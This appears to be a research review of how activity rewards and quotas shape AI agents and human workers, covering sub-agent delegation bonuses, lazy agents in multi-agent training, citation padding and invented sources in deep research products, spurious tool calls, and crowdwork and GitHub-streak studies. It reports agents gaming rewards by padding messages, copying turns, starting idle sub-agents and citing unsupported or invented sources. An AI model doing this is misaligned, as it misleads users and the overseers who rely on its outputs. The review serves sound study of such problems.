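The developers added the first term to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does all the work itself and never learns to delegate. The same problem led the image models to abandon their tools. They added the second term to prevent "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator starts many sub-agents without meaningfully dividing the work.

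But a finished subtask isn't necessarily useful. If an orchestrator gives ten sub-agents the same easy lookup, all ten will probably finish, and the orchestrator can do well on the first two terms, since only the third depends on whether the work helped.

Kimi Team therefore reduces both λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, much as Song and colleagues withdrew their search bonus after the first stage. If the training method divides by the spread of rewards, as GRPO does, even a tiny λ could keep its full effect in groups where every attempt is equally successful. When λ finally reaches zero would then matter more than its gradual decline.

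### Counting only the slowest sub-agent

Kimi Team also limits how long an attempt can take, measured in "critical steps":

$$C = \sum_t \big(m_t + \max_i s_{i,t}\big).$$

Here *C* is the number of critical steps, *t* is a stage of the work, *m*<sub>*t*</sub> is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in that stage, and *s*<sub>*i*,*t*</sub> is the number taken by sub-agent *i*. Because sub-agents in the same stage run in parallel, only the slowest one's steps count toward *C*. Suppose a task takes 12 steps of work, and starting a group of sub-agents takes the orchestrator one step.

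| Who does the work | Critical steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator alone | 12 | 12 |
| Three sub-agents, with 4 steps each | 5 | 13 |
| Three sub-agents, with 10, 1 and 1 steps | 11 | 13 |
| Three sub-agents with 4 steps each, and seven that do 2 pointless steps each | 5 | 27 |

Dividing the work evenly more than halves the number of critical steps. Seven idle sub-agents leave that number unchanged, although the system does about twice as much work in total. Once the bonuses have faded, training no longer rewards the orchestrator for starting idle sub-agents, but it doesn't penalize this either unless they make the result worse. The habit might therefore last, as it did in the agents that Dong and colleagues trained, which kept calling image tools after the reward for doing so had ended.

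Accuracy and the number of active sub-agents rose together during training. On broad web searches, delegation was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and raised the F1 score for the items found from 72.8% to 79.0%. These figures show that the trained system can delegate usefully, but not that the bonuses were necessary. Kimi Team also built training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit, and these might have been enough to teach delegation. In describing the reward, Kimi Team gives no rate for either failure and no comparison with an orchestrator trained without the bonuses.

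The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) notes that Kimi has not disclosed the schedule for fading the bonuses or enough detail about ablations for others to reproduce the method. The survey describes the first term as a reward for gains in speed, whereas the developers describe it as a reward for starting sub-agents. The difference matters because idle sub-agents would earn nothing under a reward for speed.

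### Parallel work that saves no time

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks and found that running more sub-agents at once did not reliably save more time. It measured how many sub-agents each model kept running at once, and how much longer the same work would have taken one piece at a time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Kimi K2.5's average score across the eight types of task was 32.8, compared with 50.5 for GPT-5.4, which scored highest. On five of the eight types, spending more did not necessarily bring better results.

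The benchmark doesn't let the orchestrator use tools or answer by itself, so it tests how well a model delegates but not whether it works alone when that would be better. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) let the agents choose whether to delegate. They ran three coding agents on 354 programming tasks, once with sub-agents available and once without. The tasks range in length from fixing one issue in existing software (SWE-bench Verified) to sustained development with thousands of lines of code (LoopsBench).

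| Agent | Short tasks solved with sub-agents | Short tasks solved without | Longest tasks solved with sub-agents | Longest tasks solved without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 71.0% | 71.0% | 25.0% | 21.4% |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 59.0% | 83.0% | 21.4% | 7.1% |
| Kimi Code (Kimi K3) | 59.0% | 77.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Two of the agents solved far fewer short tasks when they could delegate. On the 28 longest tasks, Claude Code solved four more and Codex one more, but these gains are less certain because there were so few tasks. Across all the tasks, the agents used between 1.41 and 3.31 times as many tokens with sub-agents available. Their average running time was longer in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. Even when an agent solved the same task with and without sub-agents available, it finished sooner with them in only 102 of 366 cases.

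In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for handling biological sequences. It divided the work among 20 sub-agents, giving them different commands to write, but then waited for all of them to report back. Only two had done so by the deadline. The main agent never combined their work, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

Li and colleagues also looked for coordination failures in all 1,062 runs where sub-agents were available and identified 804. In 47 of these, the work looked parallel but the important part still happened in sequence, which is close to what the Kimi team calls spurious parallelism. In another 154, agents spread the work so widely that they exhausted their budget. The experiment compared ways of running the agents, not ways of training them, so it can't show whether a reward for delegation caused any of these failures.

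### Messages that nobody uses

A sub-agent's work is wasted if no other agent uses what it reports. Before language agents existed, researchers studied this problem in small neural networks that had to invent their own signals. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) separated two requirements for communication in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. "Positive signaling" means that a message is related to what the sender observes or intends to do. "Positive listening" means that the message changes what the receiver believes or does. They found circumstances in which agents learned to signal but not to listen, a result that *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) built on. A reward for informative messages would give those senders full credit even though their messages had no effect.

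Shutting off the messages doesn't show whether agents used them. As *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) explains, performance may drop because the message channel gave the networks extra capacity that helped them learn, even if they never communicated. Lowe and colleagues test this more directly by checking whether a message changes the receiver's behaviour.

In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) turned both requirements into training bonuses. They wanted to break a deadlock in which the speaker sends random symbols and the listener rightly ignores them, so the speaker has no reason to send anything better. In one of their tasks, each agent sees a different handwritten digit. The speaker sends one of 20 symbols, and the listener has to give the sum of the two digits.

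The signalling bonus is based on the mutual information between the message *m* and the speaker's experience *x*:

$$I(m,x) = H(m) - H(m \mid x).$$

*H*(*m*) measures how varied the messages are overall, and *H*(*m* | *x*) measures how unpredictable the message remains given what the speaker saw. If all ten digits are equally common and the speaker uses a separate symbol for each, the mutual information is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. It is zero if the speaker always sends the same symbol or picks one at random. Messages that carry no information about what the speaker saw therefore earn nothing, which makes the bonus harder to exploit than one based on the number of messages.

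A speaker can still earn this bonus by sending useless information. If handwriting came in ten equally common slants, a speaker that reported the slant would also reach 3.3 bits without helping the listener to add. The listening bonus has a similar weakness, since it rewards the listener for acting differently when it receives messages, whether or not it acts better. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that most policies that maximise these bonuses do not earn a high task reward. They kept the task reward and used the bonuses only to get communication started. Agents trained this way performed better and learned to communicate more consistently.

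Zhang's survey reports that language agents may pad their messages to collect partial credit when a judge scores each message individually. It gives no measurements of how often this happens.

### Agents that leave the work to others

Without a reward for taking part, one agent in a team can stop contributing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, using an existing system called ReMA. In ReMA, two agents take turns working on a mathematics problem. One plans the solution and the other carries out the reasoning, and both learn from a reward for the final answer.

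After training, the reasoning agent often left its turn blank, copied the planner's text or summarised it. To measure its contribution, the experimenters blocked the model from attending to a given turn and checked how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew.

The trained two-agent team averaged 52.0% across seven mathematics tests, less than the 55.1% averaged by a single agent trained in the usual way from the same seven-billion-parameter model.

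Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training formula, which divides each attempt's update by its number of turns. For a successful attempt with an advantage of +1, each turn gets a weight of 0.5 if there are two turns but only about 0.17 if there are six. Training therefore reinforces short successful attempts more strongly, and attempts with a lazy agent tend to be short. Under the same formula, short failed attempts get a larger penalty per turn (−0.5 for two turns and about −0.17 for six), although Zhang and colleagues argue that their penalty is smaller. The division should therefore encourage laziness mainly on problems that the team can often solve.

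They removed the division, rewarded each turn for influencing the next, and taught the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that helped. The corrected team averaged 58.4%, about three points more than the single agent. It scored 52.3% on a test of olympiad problems, compared with 47.9% when the division was put back and 45.3% without the reward for influence.

The experiments did not include a simple participation bonus, which might have stopped the blank turns but would also have rewarded copied ones. Telling the trained agents not to give trivial responses raised the score on one test only slightly, from 74.4% to 75.6%, and the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

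## Citation counts and unneeded calls in released systems

In training experiments, researchers set the reward and can change it. Outsiders usually can't see how a company trained a commercial product, so they have to study its behaviour instead. They can examine which answers people and benchmarks favour, and how many of a system's citations and tool calls contribute anything.

### Do people prefer more citations?

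For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where two unnamed language models with web search answered each visitor's question, and the visitor could vote for the better response. In seven weeks they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models.

They analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength θ and predicts a vote from the difference between the two strengths. They then added features of the responses, such as the number of citations:

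$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \beta\,d.$$

Here *d* is the normalised difference in the feature between the two responses, and β measures how strongly *d* is associated with the votes. For the number of citations, β was 0.209, so between equally strong models, a one-unit lead in *d* would raise a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. Longer responses also won more often, with a β of 0.334.

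For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model compare each claim with the page cited for it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly (β = 0.27) as citations that supported their claims (β = 0.29). The estimate for citations that contradicted their claims was not statistically significant.

These are correlations. A longer answer has room for more citations, and the description of the test on irrelevant citations includes no mention of adjusting for length. Some of the "irrelevant" citations led to pages on a related topic, or to pages that the claim distorted only slightly, so they weren't all worthless.

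The preference also depends on the request. It was strongest for analysis and not significant for guidance, such as help with debugging. Models that reason at length before answering generally did well in the votes, although they cited fewer sources than comparable models that don't reason at length.

Developers often use language models instead of human voters to judge answers. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), four such judges favoured answers with more diverse citations by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points, but their preferences about the total number of citations were mixed. The judges couldn't open the cited pages, so they couldn't reward answers for citing sources that supported their claims.

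### How benchmarks score citations

A deep research agent searches the web many times and writes a long report with citations. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, test such agents on 100 tasks written by experts in 22 fields. A language model extracts each statement together with the page it cites, merges statements that cite the same page for the same fact, and decides whether the page supports what remains. If the report on task *t* has *N*<sub>*t*</sub> distinct citations and *S*<sub>*t*</sub> of them are supported, the two scores over *T* tasks are

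$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{S_t}{N_t}, \qquad \text{effective citations} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t S_t.$$

A raw count would average *N*<sub>*t*</sub> instead. Suppose one report has 40 citations, 36 of them supported, and another has 120, 60 of them supported. The second report scores higher on the raw count, by 120 to 40, and on the effective count, by 60 to 36, although half its citations are unsupported. The first report scores higher only on citation accuracy, by 90% to 50%.

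The results for four products from spring 2025 show the same tension. The last column is an estimate that assumes the average accuracy applies to all of a product's citations taken together.

| Product | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report | Unsupported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 | about 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 | about 12 |
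| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 | about 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 | about 2 |

Counting only supported citations removes the credit for false ones, but the score still behaves like recall, so an agent could raise it by padding a report with true, well-sourced facts that nobody needs. It could apparently also cite five pages for one fact and receive credit five times, since the merging step compares only statements that cite the same page. Citation accuracy instead favors citing too little, since a report with one easily supported citation scores 100%. Du and colleagues publish both scores, which makes either strategy easier to spot. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) still uses both. Neither score measures whether the agent used the cited evidence to reach its conclusions.

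*ReportBench* (2025) compares an agent's references with those in published academic surveys. Gemini Deep Research cited 32.4 references per report and OpenAI Deep Research 9.9, but they found almost the same share of the surveys' references, 3.6% and 3.3%. Their precision, the share of their own references that also appeared in the surveys, was 14.5% and 38.5%, or roughly five matching references per report for Gemini and four for OpenAI. Gemini's unmatched references could still be useful, since no survey cites every relevant paper.

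### What audits of citations have found

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring padding. They put 303 questions to public search and research products and had a language model check every statement against every source the product listed. They then calculated the smallest set of sources that would still support every statement the full list supported. They call the share of listed sources in that set "source necessity", which amounts to a removal test for sources.

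| Deep research product, August 2025 | Sources listed | Sources never cited in the text | Source necessity | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.3 | 0% | 87.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat | 57.2 | 66.3% | 63.2% | 72.3% |
| Gemini | 33.2 | 14.5% | 33.1% | 50.3% |
| Perplexity | 7.7 | 57.5% | 5.5% | 58.0% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 32.6% | 31.2% | 62.1% |

GPT-5 listed more than twice as many sources as Perplexity, and nearly all of GPT-5's were necessary, so the number of sources is a poor guide to padding. Perplexity's necessity was low partly because its sources supported very few of its statements, and a source that supports nothing can't be necessary. The figures are also imprecise, as the judge's decisions about support had a correlation of only 0.62 with human decisions. The paper also gives Gemini's accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another.

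The problem persists in newer models. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Some of these failures may come from the scoring, which applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it.

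Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute this to information overload. Alternatively, an agent limited to two calls may make fewer and simpler claims. The starting figures may also be based on very few citations (78.6% is 11 out of 14, for example), though Claude's decline was fairly steady across the seven limits. More searching evidently didn't produce better-supported reports here, and the agents' instructions already required a minimum amount of searching.

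In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked whether the web addresses cited by AI systems exist. They counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this measure, two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search.

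Most of that gap came from Gemini's agent, which cited 113 addresses per report and invented 13.3% of them. OpenAI's agent cited 41 and invented 3.5%. The four OpenAI models with ordinary search cited far fewer addresses, but each invented a larger share of them. An agent can therefore cite more addresses without inventing a larger share.

Invented sources are also easier to detect than real sources that are miscited. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), biomedical agents invented only 0.7% of 4,863 citations, but 15.9% of the real ones didn't support the claim. Automated judges are still unreliable at checking whether a source supports a claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight of them on a deliberately difficult set of citations, and their F1 scores for factual support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. A gap of a few points between two products therefore means little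 in an audit that relies on these judges.

### From preferences to padded citations

If people vote for responses with irrelevant citations, a model trained to win votes should learn to add them. This is an inference, because none of these studies trained a model on such votes and then counted its citations. An unsupported citation in a finished report could be padding, but the agent could equally have misread the page.

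The closest experiment is an ablation in *DR Tulu* (2025), which continued training a research agent from the same intermediate version twice, once with a reward for citations and once without. The average score on four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. The reward evidently wasn't needed for quality at that stage, but the scores don't show whether it changed the number of useless citations.

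To test this directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on the votes as people cast them and another on votes adjusted to remove the advantage of a higher citation count. If the first copy added more unsupported or redundant citations than the second, the voters' preference for higher citation counts would be the cause.

### Searches triggered by an irrelevant tag

Unneeded tool calls can also appear when the reward does not favour activity. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this in a laboratory experiment reported in *Spurious Tool Use*. They trained a released model, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, to use a web search and a Python interpreter on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, whatever tools the agent had used.

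They put a meaningless tag, which looked like a reference number from a web index, in front of every factual question and left the mathematics problems untagged. After training, they gave the agent new mathematics problems, each with and without the tag. In this counterfactual design, the problem is the same both times, so a consistent difference in how often the agent searches must come from the tag.

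| Training | Searches with the tag | Searches without the tag | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.0% | +0.1 |
| Questions without tags | 1.5% | 0.1% | +1.4 |
| Tag on factual questions | 40.1% | 0.9% | +39.2 |
| The same, with a penalty for unneeded calls | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0 |

These figures are for school-level word problems. On harder mathematics, the tag raised searching by 19.9 points. Two other cues associated with looking things up, a "reference" label and an instruction about the answer's format, raised it by 7.7 to 21.7 points across the two sets of problems.

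The extra searches don't count as padding, because training included no tagged mathematics problems and so never rewarded searching on them. The agent learned that searching earned a reward on factual questions, which always carried the tag. Yang and colleagues also weakened the link between the cue and searching, using the format instruction as the cue. The effect persisted as long as at least 80% of the examples with the cue called for a search, but disappeared at 70%.

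The reverse experiment had almost no effect. Yang and colleagues put tags that suggested programming on the mathematics problems, then tested the agent on factual questions. The tags raised its use of Python by at most 5.2 points, and an agent trained without tags showed nearly the same difference.

Yang and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to what the agent had learned. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed at 45% to 50% on mathematics. If searching often turns a wrong answer into a right one, GRPO strengthens the agent's tendency to search in response to everything in the prompt, including the tag. If using Python doesn't improve its answers, the agent doesn't develop a growing habit of using Python that a tag could trigger.

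The meaning of the tag also mattered. Programming tags on the factual questions, which the agent did learn to answer, raised needless searching by no more than 3.5 points. Search tags on the mathematics problems had no meaningful effect on the use of Python. However, the experiment covers only two tools, one of which the agent learned to use well, and has a single run of 30 training steps for each condition. A run in which the agent mastered Python would test the explanation properly.

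The penalty that removed the effect uses a second model to judge whether a competent model could answer the question without the tool. Each call judged unnecessary subtracts 0.5 from the reward. A correct answer therefore earns 0.5 after one such call and −0.5 after three, which is less than a wrong answer with no calls. Accuracy on the tagged word problems was 92.8% with the penalty and 83.0% without it.

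This definition of need is strict and excludes even useful double-checking. The reported results with the penalty are for mathematics, where searching rarely helps, so they don't show whether the agent still searched enough on factual questions.

### Exploring after the answer is within reach

Choi, Han and Lee (2026), in *JET*, studied agents that answer questions about large collections of computer code by searching and reading files. To find out when an agent had read enough, they made it answer after every step, three times over, and a language model scored the answers against a reference. If *S̄*<sub>*i*</sub> is the average score after step *i*, the "golden step" is the earliest one with the highest average:

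$$i^* = \min\{\,i : \bar S_i = \max_j \bar S_j\,\}.$$

If the averages after six steps are 20, 31, 38, 38, 37 and 38, the golden step is the third, where the average first reaches its highest value. Choi and colleagues call the three later steps over-exploration. Noise can shift the golden step. If it raised the last average to 38.2, the golden step would be the sixth, although the agent had learned almost nothing since the third. In one real case, an agent's answer after three calls scored higher than the answer it gave after 26 more.

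The golden step can be identified only in hindsight, so Choi and colleagues trained agents to stop earlier and tested whether they still did as well on new questions. They cut off each training example at the golden step, added a short explanation of why the information was sufficient, and gave that explanation five times the normal weight in training. They trained two eight-billion-parameter models this way, using as examples either the model's own attempts or those of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

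| Training | Qwen3: calls | Qwen3: score out of 50 | Ministral 3: calls | Ministral 3: score out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 30.9 | 14.7 | 35.8 |
| Own attempts, cut by JET | 12.2 | 30.8 | 12.9 | 34.8 |
| Claude's attempts, uncut | 22.7 | 37.1 | 23.7 | 35.1 |
| Claude's attempts, cut by JET | 16.7 | 35.9 | 19.1 | 36.9 |

Training Qwen3 on its own shortened attempts cut its average from 18 calls to about 12 and barely changed its score, so about six of the original calls were unneeded. The evidence for Ministral is weaker, because its average fell by less than two calls and its score dropped by a point. Ministral did worse when Choi and colleagues instead cut every training example at an arbitrary point, halfway through. It then made only 6.8 calls, but its score fell to 29.7.

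Training Ministral to imitate Claude's full attempts added nine calls per question and slightly lowered its score. The training didn't reward activity, but the model copied the length of the attempts along with their content and often reached the limit of 30 steps. Instructions can also increase the number of calls. When Choi and colleagues told the untrained Qwen3 that it had a budget of 29 calls and gave it guidance on using them, it made 26.1 calls instead of 18.1. They think it was following the guidance to explore broadly.

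The experiment doesn't explain why the two models explored too much to begin with. Their developers' original training might have rewarded tool use, or the habit might have come from examples, as it did here.

### What would show that a quota was the cause

To tell whether an activity requirement caused a high call count, researchers need to compare the agent with one that has the same training, instructions and call limit but no requirement. They should run each version several times, because single runs can differ by chance, and compare the number of unneeded calls rather than all calls. If the agent with the requirement makes nine calls, five of them unneeded, and the other makes seven, four of them unneeded, then the requirement has added one unneeded call and one useful one. The other four unneeded calls have some other cause.

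Researchers could use Choi and colleagues' method of forcing early answers to count unneeded calls when no list of required calls exists. Only the developer of a commercial system can repeat its training. Outsiders can vary the instructions and see how the number of calls changes, but this tests a quota in the prompt, not one in the reward.

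## What happens when people work to quotas

Employers and websites set activity requirements for people long before anyone trained an AI agent with one. They pay for each item produced, or reward anyone who reaches a target. Some evidence on how people respond comes from randomised experiments, which are easiest to run on small online jobs.

### Paying for words or for whole puzzles

In crowdwork, many people do short online tasks, such as labelling an image or transcribing a few seconds of speech, for a few cents each. The best-known marketplace is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where customers usually pay per task and can reject poor work. A worker whose work is rejected earns nothing for it and gets a lower approval rating.

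Companies that pay crowdworkers by the hour may set them productivity quotas. Paying per task encourages efficiency, but *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out that workers can also earn more by rushing. A worker quoted in *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* says people try to earn a decent hourly wage, so they will probably rush a task that pays too little.

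Mason and Watts (2009) ran two experiments on how pay affects this kind of work. In the first, described in the Penn Gazette, workers put jumbled traffic-camera images back in order. Workers paid more per task, up to 10 cents instead of 1, did more tasks but were no more accurate. According to Watts, those already doing badly just turned in more mediocre work. Mason and Watts attribute this to anchoring: better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so the higher pay didn't motivate them to take more care. They conclude that paying more "may get the work done faster, but not better" (quoted in *Related Academic Work 7*, a student project's blog post).

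In the second experiment, workers looked for words hidden in puzzles. Some earned a piece rate for each word they found. Others worked to a quota and were paid only for completed puzzles. The quota led to better work for less pay.

Suppose, for example, that a puzzle hides ten words, of which eight take 20 seconds each to find and the last two take 90 seconds each. If the employer pays one cent per word, the easy words earn 3 cents a minute and the hard ones about 0.7 cents, so a worker does best to leave the hard words and start a new puzzle. If the employer instead pays 8 cents for a completed puzzle and nothing otherwise, a worker who has found the eight easy words can earn 8 cents in three more minutes, or about 2.7 cents a minute. Starting a new puzzle would earn only about 1.4 cents a minute, so the worker finishes the current one. The employer then pays 8 cents instead of 10 for the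 ten words.

This quota worked because it counted finished units that the employer could check. Workers couldn't fill a puzzle with useless words, since only the hidden ones counted. Rewarding an agent for each subtask it solves would be similar. A quota of five searches is different, because an agent can meet it without solving anything.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, mention a well-known case that also fits this explanation. Workers at a company that fits car windscreens performed significantly better after it switched from hourly pay to pay per windscreen installed. An installed windscreen is also a finished unit, and it is much harder to fake than a search.

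### When the minimum is too easy

Ho and colleagues also tested what happens when people know that very little work is enough. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread articles of 500 to 700 words for a base payment of 50 cents, and planted 20 typos in each article. They guaranteed half the workers this payment for finding at least one typo, which was trivial because the first typo came before the third line. They also offered some workers an extra dollar, either unconditionally or for finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found.

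A second experiment, with 585 workers, varied the target for the dollar bonus. The table shows how many more or fewer typos workers found than others in the same experiment who received the ordinary payment, with no stated minimum and no bonus.

| Payment rule | Difference in typos found |
|---|---|
| Basic pay guaranteed for one typo | −1.5 |
| Extra dollar for everyone | +1.3 |
| Extra dollar for everyone, basic pay guaranteed for one typo | about 0 |
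| Dollar bonus for 75% of the typos others found (first experiment) | +1.3 |
| Dollar bonus for five typos | about −0.8 |
| Dollar bonus for 25% of the typos others found | +1.1 |
| Dollar bonus for 75% of the typos others found (second experiment) | +1.2 |
| Dollar bonus for 100% of the typos others found | no significant difference |

The figures of 0 and −0.8 combine differences that Ho and colleagues report separately. They didn't test either figure for significance, and the gain of 1.1 falls just short of the usual standard for significance.

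The guarantee was in effect a quota of one typo, and workers found fewer typos under it. An agent that simply maximised its pay would have stopped at the first typo, whatever other workers did. But the group with a target of five typos stopped reading no earlier in the article than the group with a target of 25%, so its members presumably read less carefully or reported fewer of the typos they saw.

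The comparison between those two groups is the most useful for anyone setting a minimum. The article had 20 typos, so 25% of what others found could never be more than five, and the two targets were practically the same. But workers with the percentage target found 1.9 more typos on average, perhaps because they didn't know how many they needed and kept looking to be safe.

Uncertainty can also explain why the guarantee reduced effort. A Mechanical Turk worker who isn't told the standard has to guess how much work the customer will accept. Ho and colleagues argue that ordinary payments therefore act as if they depended on performance. Promising to accept any work that finds at least one typo removes that incentive. A stated minimum can therefore lower quality even if everyone exceeds it, which the simple arithmetic of quotas doesn't predict.

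None of these rules rewarded padding, because Ho and colleagues counted only real typos. A minimum word count or time on the task would be closer to an agent's quota of tool calls, since a worker can meet the first by adding filler and the second by waiting. The experiments also predate language models that can write fluent filler and so make a word count much easier to meet.

### When a bonus improves the work

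Ho and colleagues found that higher pay alone improved proofreading, but Mason and Watts found that it didn't improve image sorting. Ho and colleagues think the results differ because of what workers believed about the standard. Workers may already do well enough to be paid if a task is easy or its instructions make the standard clear, but when they are unsure of the standard, higher pay gives them more to lose from a rejection. *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* found that pay affected whether workers were satisfied and stayed in a study but not how well they performed, and suggests that the risk of rejection is the reason. Several other studies reviewed in *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research* also found no gain in accuracy from higher pay.

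Paying for quality can cost less than paying everyone more. In the first proofreading experiment, the bonus for finding 75% of the typos improved the work about as much as paying everyone an extra dollar, but the average payment was 97 cents instead of $1.50. This implies that about 47% of workers earned the bonus.

The bonus also had to be large enough to notice. In another test, Ho and colleagues offered 5 cents, 50 cents or a dollar for the same target. Each extra dollar led workers to find 1.4 more typos on average, and the smallest bonus had little or no effect. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that bonus size alone didn't change quality or effort, but the smallest bonus it tested was already four times the basic payment, and every group was offered a bonus. Workers did respond when the bonus changed between two similar tasks.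 They worked harder and better on the second task when its bonus was larger than the first, and less hard and less well when it was smaller.

Even a large bonus can't help if more effort doesn't improve the result. For each of four tasks, Ho and colleagues checked whether people who spent longer did better.

| Task | Did more time go with better work? | Did a quality bonus help? |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Yes, 0.42 more typos per minute | Yes |
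| Spotting differences between images | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | Yes |
| Copying out handwriting | No | No clear effect |
| Transcribing accented speech | No | No clear effect |

Without a bonus, workers already copied about 95% of the handwriting correctly, so they had little room to improve. That doesn't explain the speech task, where accuracy was about 75%, but those workers may have been unable to make out the words. The link between time and quality is only a correlation, since careful people may both take longer and do better, but it supports a simple test an employer can run before offering a bonus. The spreadsheet agent in *Screenshots or Tools?* had a similar problem, because the bonus led it to make more attempts but couldn't give it the skill it lacked.

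Shaw, Horton and Chen compared fourteen incentive schemes in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011). Some were only messages, such as a warning that someone would review the answers or an appeal to do the right thing (from their slides, *Epistemic Crowdsourcing*). Others paid for accuracy, paid for agreement with other workers, or imposed fines.

Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) quotes the main result. Workers in the control group averaged 2.08 correct answers, and two schemes each added almost half a correct answer. One fined workers for disagreeing with others. The other, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, tied pay to how well workers predicted others' answers. The social and psychological incentives had no measurable effect.

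The gain was almost a quarter of the control group's score, but most of the fourteen schemes did little. According to Ho and colleagues, the performance bonuses were only 3 cents on a basic payment of 30, which may have been too small to matter. Both successful schemes also made workers think about an answer they couldn't see, much as the percentage target did in the proofreading experiment. Agreement is a risky measure of quality, though, because it rewards workers for a mistake if most of them make it.

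### What developers did when GitHub stopped counting

A change to GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code, gave researchers a chance to study whether people pad their work for months to keep a number high. Experiments on tasks that last a few minutes can't show this.

Until May 2016, every developer's profile showed the length of their current and longest streaks. A streak is a run of consecutive days with at least one contribution, such as a saved change to the code or a report of a problem. Keeping a streak going therefore means meeting a quota of one contribution per day. Missing a day resets the current streak to zero, so developers lose more when the streak is longer. If developers value their streaks, they should be most willing to make an empty contribution near the end of a long one.

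GitHub removed both counters without warning. In *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) treated the removal as a natural experiment, meaning a change that researchers didn't make but can study much as they would an experiment. They reconstructed the daily activity of 433,138 developers from more than 290 million contributions and compared it before and after the removal.

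| Measure | With counters | Without counters |
|---|---|---|
| Streaks of at least 14 days that passed 100 days | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Days with a single contribution, in streaks of at least 60 days | 36% | 32% |
| The same, near the end of the streak | over 40% | about 36% |
| Weekend share of contributions, developers with a streak of at least 20 days | 24.3% | 24.0% |

The first row compares streaks that began in early 2016 with those that began in early 2017. The other rows compare the year before the change with the year after.

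After the streak counters were removed, long streaks became much rarer, and days with a single contribution became less common, particularly near the end of a streak. Both changes fit the idea that some developers had been contributing just to keep their streaks going. But the counters don't explain most of the single-contribution days, whose share of the days in long streaks fell by only about a ninth, from 36% to 32%. Calling the whole 36% padding would exaggerate the counters' effect many times over.

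Even the four-point estimate is uncertain. Fewer developers kept up a 60-day streak without the counters, and those who did may have been people with plenty to do every day, so the average could have fallen even if their habits stayed the same. The counters could still explain the fall if the people who dropped out were the ones padding, but slower changes over the two years could also have contributed.

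The evidence on weekend work is better in this respect. Moldon and colleagues repeated their analysis as if GitHub had removed the counters in earlier weeks of 2016, and found no drop as large as the one after the actual removal. Over a full year, however, the change in weekend work was tiny.

They also didn't measure whether the contributions were useful. They think someone who logs in to keep a streak alive is unlikely to do valuable work, which is plausible. But one contribution can contain a whole day's programming, and a developer could also finish two pieces of work on Saturday and hold one back for Sunday. That isn't padding, because it meets the quota without adding anything that could be removed.

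The study has other limits. Moldon and colleagues could include only developers whose location they knew, because a streak depends on the local date. They excluded suspicious accounts but had to assume that few of the others had changed the dates on their contributions. GitHub kept the coloured calendar of daily activity, so some incentive to contribute every day remained.

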